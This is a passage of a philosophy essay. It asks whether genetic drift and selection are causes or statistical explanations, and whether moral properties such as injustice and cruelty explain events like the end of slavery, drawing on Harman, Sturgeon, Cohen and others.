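A statisticalist can accept the result and compare it to tossing coins. The proportion of heads typically differs from one half by about 11 percentage points in 20 tosses and by 0.8 points in 4,000. Small samples vary more than large ones whatever they are samples of, and we don't need a force to explain it. *Autonomous Statistical Explanations and Natural Selection*, a reply to Shapiro and Sober, defends explanations that cite features of a probability distribution and no causes. It compares them, for example, to Francis Galton's explanation of why the children of very tall parents tend to be closer to average height. According to the paper, Sober's forces describe Darwin's own theory well enough, but the modern genetic theory explains statistically, and accepting this doesn't require calling selection epiphenomenal.

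Matthen, in *Drift and "Statistically Abstractive Explanation"*, treats drift as a product of what such explanations leave out. Population geneticists deliberately ignore many factors that affect which organisms reproduce, because those factors are irrelevant to their theory. The outcome then looks uncertain because of this omission, not because of nature itself. A geneticist who knew every gene and every accident in a small population might not need chance to explain the outcome.

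The reply to Shapiro and Sober also compares selection with the diffusion of a gas, but this comparison supports the causal view at least as much as it supports the reply. Removing the partition from a box causes the gas to spread into the empty half, even though no force draws it there. Leaving the partition in place would have prevented this. Similarly, starting with 20 flies instead of 4,000 caused the outcomes to vary more, although it did not determine which way any one population would go.

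The statisticalist can still rightly point out that what the experimenters changed was the number of founders. If "drift" means the resulting variation, then the number of founders causes drift, and the experiment does not show drift causing anything. If "drift" means the chance process of drawing the founders, as Millstein would say, then it is a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* describes a "logjam of competing definitions", and part of the dispute over this experiment is about which definition to use.

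### Is the cause in the population or in the flies?

Bourrat agrees that drift is a cause but locates it in individuals, by which he means single copies of a gene together with their surroundings. He imagines a population with equal numbers of A and B flies, in which a second gene has ten equally common versions that affect reproduction. If there are ten flies of each type, the chance that a given A fly has at least one B counterpart with the same version of the second gene is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. With 2,000 of each, it is almost certain. So in a small group, A and B flies are more likely to differ in which versions of the second gene they carry, and one type may reproduce more for reasons unrelated to A or B.

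If the founders were all clones apart from the gene of interest, this source of variation would disappear, however few founders there were. Dobzhansky and N. P. Spassky came close to testing this in 1962. They started ten populations with 20 flies each. In five, all the founders descended from a single pair, and in the other five, the founders' parents came from different regions. The outcomes varied much less among the populations that descended from single pairs. On Woodward's account, an explanation is better if the relation it cites holds under a wider range of changes. Bourrat therefore concludes that the flies' genetic backgrounds explain the results better than the number of founders does.

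This is a good reason to prefer an explanation that mentions genetic backgrounds. But the number of founders is still a cause in populations whose founders are diverse, just as a light switch is a cause even though it does nothing during a power cut. It is also not obvious that Bourrat's explanation is about individuals, because whether an A fly has a matching B fly depends on which other flies are present, and diversity is a property of a group. Bourrat allows two exceptions. If the number of offspring a fly leaves is truly random, populations of clones will also vary more when they start with 20 flies than with 4,000, and population size is then a legitimate cause. He says the same of some cases in which a type's fitness depends on how common it is.

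### What the two sides disagree about

Statisticalists and causalists disagree mainly about what a cause is. They already agree about the formula, the insects and the fruit flies. Biologists argue about how much of evolution is due to drift, especially at the molecular level, but both sides could accept either answer. In a discussion of selection, Zhang cites Stuart Glennan's 2009 proposal that production takes place among individuals, while properties of populations are causally relevant to what happens. On that proposal, each side is right about one of these two relations, and Kim and the defenders of difference-making disagree over the same two.

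If statisticalists rely on production alone, it is hard for them to deny that populations are causes without also denying that organisms are. Abbott looks below organisms for causes, saying that evolution is epiphenomenal and has no causal power because DNA and other lower-level mechanisms always "turn the causal crank". By that standard, an insect's escape from a spider has no more causal power than selection does, because molecules in the insect's muscles produced the movement. Anyone who counts the escape as a cause but not selection needs a reason for treating organisms differently from both molecules and populations.

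Abbott does not count this against evolutionary theory. He says that evolution occurs wherever there is heritable variation and the environment affects survival and reproduction, and that Darwin and Wallace could discover this without knowing about DNA. Butterfield adds that cockroaches and daffodils are fit for very different reasons, but that there are general truths about fitness that a theory of cockroaches and a theory of daffodils would not express. Both remarks are compatible with the statistical view, because they concern what the theory explains, and a regularity among births can be general whether or not selection causes any of those births.

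Zhang (2026) also shifts the discussion from causes to explanation. He requires independent evidence of a selection pressure, because inferring the pressure from the change in frequency it is meant to explain would "merely rename the outcome". To get such evidence, a biologist might measure how easily thrushes see each colour of shell. By Zhang's test, a list of all the actual births and deaths could not replace the explanation by selection without loss, because the list would not predict what would happen in other environments.

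Suppose thrushes look for whichever colour of snail is more common. When a quarter of the snails are brown, 80 per cent of the brown ones survive and 60 per cent of the yellow ones do. A model that kept these rates fixed would match that year's record, but it would predict that brown snails will make up about 86 per cent of the population after ten generations. If the two colours survive equally well once they are equally common, brown snails will level off at half the population. Zhang accepts that a model of individual encounters between predators and prey could predict this correctly, with the make-up of the population as a background condition. He also says that his requirement is compatible with denying that selection pressure is a productive cause, so a statisticalist can adopt it.

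Selection pressure differs from a force in one respect that the pull of a polymer does not. The polymer's pull also comes from counting possibilities, but it moves a bead and can be measured in newtons. Selection changes a proportion, which has no mass or position, and the same is true of the market forces that raise a price. Calling these influences forces means that the proportion or price would otherwise have stayed the same or changed differently. The Hardy–Weinberg law gives that baseline exactly for genes, but economists have to work it out separately for each market.

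## Do injustice and cruelty explain anything that the non-moral facts do not?

Historians cite injustice to explain revolts, much as biologists cite selection to explain changes in populations. Moral realists hold that injustice and cruelty are real properties of societies and actions, and the naturalists among them hold that these properties belong to the natural world. Many naturalists defend moral properties as Fodor defended money, by arguing that many different facts could realize the same property. Non-moral facts, such as who may vote or own land, realize every case of injustice, but citing the injustice seems to explain more than citing any one set of those facts. Brad Majors argued in "Moral Explanation and the Special Sciences" (2003) that if ethical naturalism is true, moral properties are causes as long as the properties of the special sciences are.

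### The proton and the cat

Gilbert Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, compared two observations. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of charged particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." Someone else turns a corner, sees children set fire to a cat, and thinks that this is wrong. Both judgments are immediate, and both depend on what the observer already believes. But it is reasonable to assume that a proton left the trail in order to explain the physicist's thought. We need only the burning cat and the observer's moral outlook to explain the other thought, so whether the act really was wrong seems irrelevant to the explanation.

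Harman considered the possibility that the children burned the cat because doing so was wrong. He answered that their belief that it was wrong would then explain what they did, whether or not the belief was true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* points out that Harman accepted some moral facts, and that he was challenging realists to show how such facts could enter into explanations. One way to do so would be to reduce them to other facts. Harman noted that facts about the average American never explain an observation, but we can define them exactly in terms of individual Americans. We can't define colours exactly in terms of other things, but mentioning them keeps explanations short. For example, something may look green because it is yellow and the light is blue. Harman thought moral facts had neither advantage, since nobody can define them exactly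 and it always seems more accurate to explain a moral judgment by the outlook of the person making it.

### Would Hitler have done it anyway?

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 with a counterfactual test, quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout. If an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would have held even if the assumption had been false. By this test, Hitler's moral depravity is relevant to explaining the Holocaust, because he would not have ordered it if he had not been depraved. The wrongness of burning the cat is also relevant to explaining why people thought it wrong. Burning the cat was wrong because it was gratuitously cruel, so the children would have had to do something else for their action not to be wrong. If they had been petting the cat, as Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) suggests, nobody would have thought it wrong.

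The test is too easy to pass. Suppose some villagers believe that all gratuitously cruel acts, and no others, are cursed. On their theory, if the act had not been cursed, it would not have been cruel, and nobody would have been horrified. By this test, the curse would then be relevant to explaining the horror. Sturgeon could answer that there are no curses, whereas cruelty really does make an act wrong. But when he applies the test, he assumes for the sake of argument that there are moral facts, so the test can show that such facts would be relevant if they existed, but not that they exist.

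Sturgeon thought the physicist was in the same position. Zhong (2010) reports in *A Non-Reductive Naturalist Approach to Moral Explanation* that Sturgeon pointed out that if the physicist's theory were badly mistaken but everything visible stayed the same, the physicist would still think a proton had gone by. So the proton is relevant only if we assume that particle physics is roughly true, and Sturgeon saw no reason to forbid a similar assumption about ethics. This is a fair reply to Harman's pair of examples, but physicists can also check for a proton in other ways. In a magnetic field, the trail's curve depends on the particle's momentum, and the trail's density depends on the particle's speed. Together these give the particle's mass, which should match a proton's. Two people who agree about everything that happened to the cat but disagree about whether it was wrong have no further measurement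 to make.

Leiter (2001), in *Moral facts and best explanations*, objects that relevance is not enough. Realists appeal to the principle that we should believe in whatever best explains our experience, so they must show that moral facts belong to the best explanation. Leiter sees no reason to think they do. In Hitler's case, the rival explanation is what he wanted, what he believed about Jews, and his power over people who would carry out his orders. The description "depraved" is more general, but it also applies to people whose vices lead them to do quite different things.

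Cruelty is a better candidate. Psychiatrists list physical cruelty to animals among the signs of conduct disorder, a persistent pattern of aggression and rule-breaking in young people. A child can be cruel in many ways, and knowing that a child is cruel supports predictions that a description of the child's movements would not. But these predictions rest on the child's willingness to cause pain. Someone who saw nothing wrong with hurting animals could make the same predictions equally well, so the wrongness of the cruelty does not seem to add anything.

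### Injustice and the end of slavery

In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton described how injustice could have effects. He held, roughly, that a social arrangement is right if well-informed people would approve of it when counting everyone's interests equally. An arrangement that heavily discounts one group's interests is likely to cause discontent, and the resulting unrest may force concessions. Railton thought this process gives societies some tendency to take more people's interests into account over time, though it does not always happen, since a group may be too weak or divided to resist.

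Cohen (1997), in *The arc of the moral universe*, makes a similar case about slavery in particular. His argument has four steps:

1. Slavery conflicted with slaves' basic interests in material well-being, autonomy and dignity.
2. This conflict is what made it unjust, because nobody free to refuse such an arrangement could reasonably have agreed to it.
3. The same conflict made slavery hard to maintain, since slaves resisted it and other people came to oppose it on moral grounds.
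4. The injustice of slavery is therefore part of the explanation of why it ended, and calling it unjust adds something to saying that it conflicted with slaves' interests.

Good historical evidence supports the third step. As many as 60,000 slaves joined a revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and in 1833 the British Parliament passed a law abolishing slavery in most of the empire. During the American Civil War, about 180,000 Black soldiers served in the Union army, and most of them had been slaves.

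In a review of *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, which reprints Cohen's essay, Michael Blake (2012) doubts that injustice generally has this effect. He considers economic inequality in the United States unjust, but notes that many poorer Americans vote against policies that would reduce it. He worries that knowing an institution is unjust may be almost no help in predicting how long it will last. He adds that slavery did not disappear as completely as its legal abolition suggests, because many of its worst features returned under Jim Crow segregation after federal troops left the South.

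One could also object that slavery was just as unjust in ancient Athens, where it lasted for centuries. Cohen can reply that a long-standing crack can help explain why a bridge collapsed in a particular storm. Blake's doubt about other institutions is harder to answer. If injustice is like a special-science property, evidence about slavery should support predictions about other unjust institutions, but it is unclear how far it does.

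Luco (2019), in *How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress*, extends the causal claim to democracy and gender equality. He identifies moral facts with natural facts about what impartially promotes well-being among people facing a social dilemma, where everyone does worse if each person pursues only their own interests. Social scientists could investigate whether such facts lead to reform. But someone who rejected Luco's definition could accept their findings and still deny that the facts are moral.

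### Interests, coercion and resentment

We can also tell the story of slavery's end without the word "unjust". Masters used force to make slaves act against their own interests, and slaves resented this and resisted when they could.

Realists often reply that non-moral explanations are too specific. Sinclair (2011), in *The Explanationist Argument For Moral Realism*, quotes David Brink's example of South Africa under apartheid. If the government had imposed slightly different restrictions on Black South Africans, there would still have been injustice and protest. By List and Menzies's two conditions, the injustice therefore makes the difference and the exact restrictions do not. But Sinclair mentions in a footnote having replaced Brink's phrase "racial oppression" with "injustice". Racial oppression is also multiply realizable, and a sociologist can identify it by looking at which group has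 power over which. Brink's argument is a good reason to prefer a general property to a list of laws, but it does not show that the general property has to be moral.

To tell whether injustice or resentment explains revolt, we need cases where one occurs without the other. Suppose a company secretly pays women less than men for the same work. The women don't know, so they don't protest. If someone publishes the payroll, they may go on strike, although the pay was just as unjust the week before. People can also revolt when they have suffered no injustice. In 1860 and 1861, eleven American states seceded, mainly to protect slavery. Losing their slaves would not have been an injustice to the slaveholders, but they resented the prospect enough to go to war. Threatened interests and resentment explain both the strike and the secession better than injustice does. Injustice is therefore more like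 total cholesterol than like temperature, because its effects depend on its form and on who knows about it.

Interests, coercion and resentment, then, seem to explain why people revolt at least as well as injustice does, and even better. It is less obvious that they can replace the moral explanation of why people with nothing to gain joined the campaign against slavery. Many British abolitionists acted because they thought slavery was unjust. Cohen argued that they thought so partly because they recognised that slavery violated slaves' legitimate interests. In his view, this amounts to saying that people came to believe slavery was unjust partly because it was.

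Harman would say that the abolitionists learned what happened on slave ships and plantations, felt sympathy and condemned it. This differs from Cohen's account mainly in leaving out the word "legitimate". If an interest is legitimate when it counts in an impartial weighing of everyone's interests, as Railton's theory suggests, both accounts may describe the same facts. Injustice would then be a cause because it would be identical to something that non-moral terms also describe, as water is identical to H2O. If legitimacy is something more than this, it is hard to see how it affected anyone's opinion.

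Zhong argues that such identities are harder to establish for moral properties than for water. People can recognise water without knowing about H₂O, but they judge an act wrong because of its other features, such as burning a cat for fun, so those features are always a rival to wrongness as the explanation of the judgment. Zhong also argues that the reductive strategy is circular. Scientists could discover what temperature is because they already knew a lot about which things were hot. Discovering what goodness is in the same way would require already knowing which things are good, and naturalists think we can know this only if goodness explains something. He concludes that naturalists should instead rely on multiple realizability, which allows a moral property to unify cases with very different non-moral features.

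Liggins (2016), in *Grounding, explanation, and multiple realization in mathematics and ethics*, argues that opponents of realism can have this generality too. They can say that a revolt occurred because the society had "an alleged realizer of injustice", meaning one of the non-moral features that would make a society unjust if realism were true. This description fits exactly the societies that realists call unjust, but people can use it without accepting realism. Critics object that the same argument would work against any higher-level property, including pain. Liggins replies that he is only offering a rival explanation, and that realists must then show it is worse than theirs. Neither his phrase nor "injustice" on its own explains why such different features should all lead to revolt.

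### Terms that evaluate

Some sceptics think the comparison with the special sciences fails because moral terms are evaluative. An economist can report a price rise without approving or disapproving of it, but someone who calls a law unjust normally condemns it. Expressivists hold that moral terms mainly serve to express such attitudes, not to refer to properties. Kim allowed for a view like this in his 1992 paper on multiple realization, where he remarked that we may have the concept "good" without there being any such property.

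Sinclair argues that expressivists can still accept moral explanations. He imagines someone called David, who uses "unjust" to express disapproval and applies it to any society with at least one of three non-moral features. If David says that injustice caused a protest movement, people who know his standards learn that the society had one of the three features and that either of the others would have had the same effect. The word "unjust" is therefore informative even if it does not refer to a property. Majors had argued that we should take talk of moral causes at face value unless we have a special reason not to. Sinclair replies that the usefulness of such talk does not favour realism if expressivists can explain that usefulness equally well.

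On Sinclair's account, people who don't know David's standards cannot assess his explanation, whereas economists can usually agree about whether a price has risen. But a term can be evaluative and still belong in science. Doctors, for example, can use "unhealthy" in explanations because they largely agree about what counts as healthy.

### Moral facts without effects

Non-naturalist realists can accept that moral facts explain no events. Zhong mentions G. E. Moore and Robert Audi, who compare moral knowledge with mathematics and think we can have moral knowledge without empirical investigation. Nobody can arrange seven square tiles into a rectangle at least two tiles long and two tiles wide, because seven is prime, but the number seven has no causal effect on the tiles. Harman anticipated the comparison and thought it failed. He argued that physicists' observations indirectly support mathematics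 because physicists use it to explain them, but that physicists never need a moral principle to explain what they observe. Zhong adds that if moral knowledge did not depend on experience, it would be very hard to explain how anyone acquires it.

In 1988 Geoffrey Sayre-McCord pointed out that Harman's test relies on evaluation. To apply it, we have to judge that one explanation is better than another and that we ought to believe the better one. We do not seem to accept these judgments because they explain observations. If they can still be true, the judgment that cruelty is wrong may be true in the same way. This reply undermines the demand that every fact we believe in help explain what we observe, but it does not show how we know any moral facts.

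Majors (2007), in *Moral explanation*, advises non-naturalists to stay open to the possibility that moral properties are causes. Non-naturalists think slavery would have been just as wrong if it had never ended, so they need moral properties to be causes only if they accept Kim's maxim that to be real is to have causal powers.
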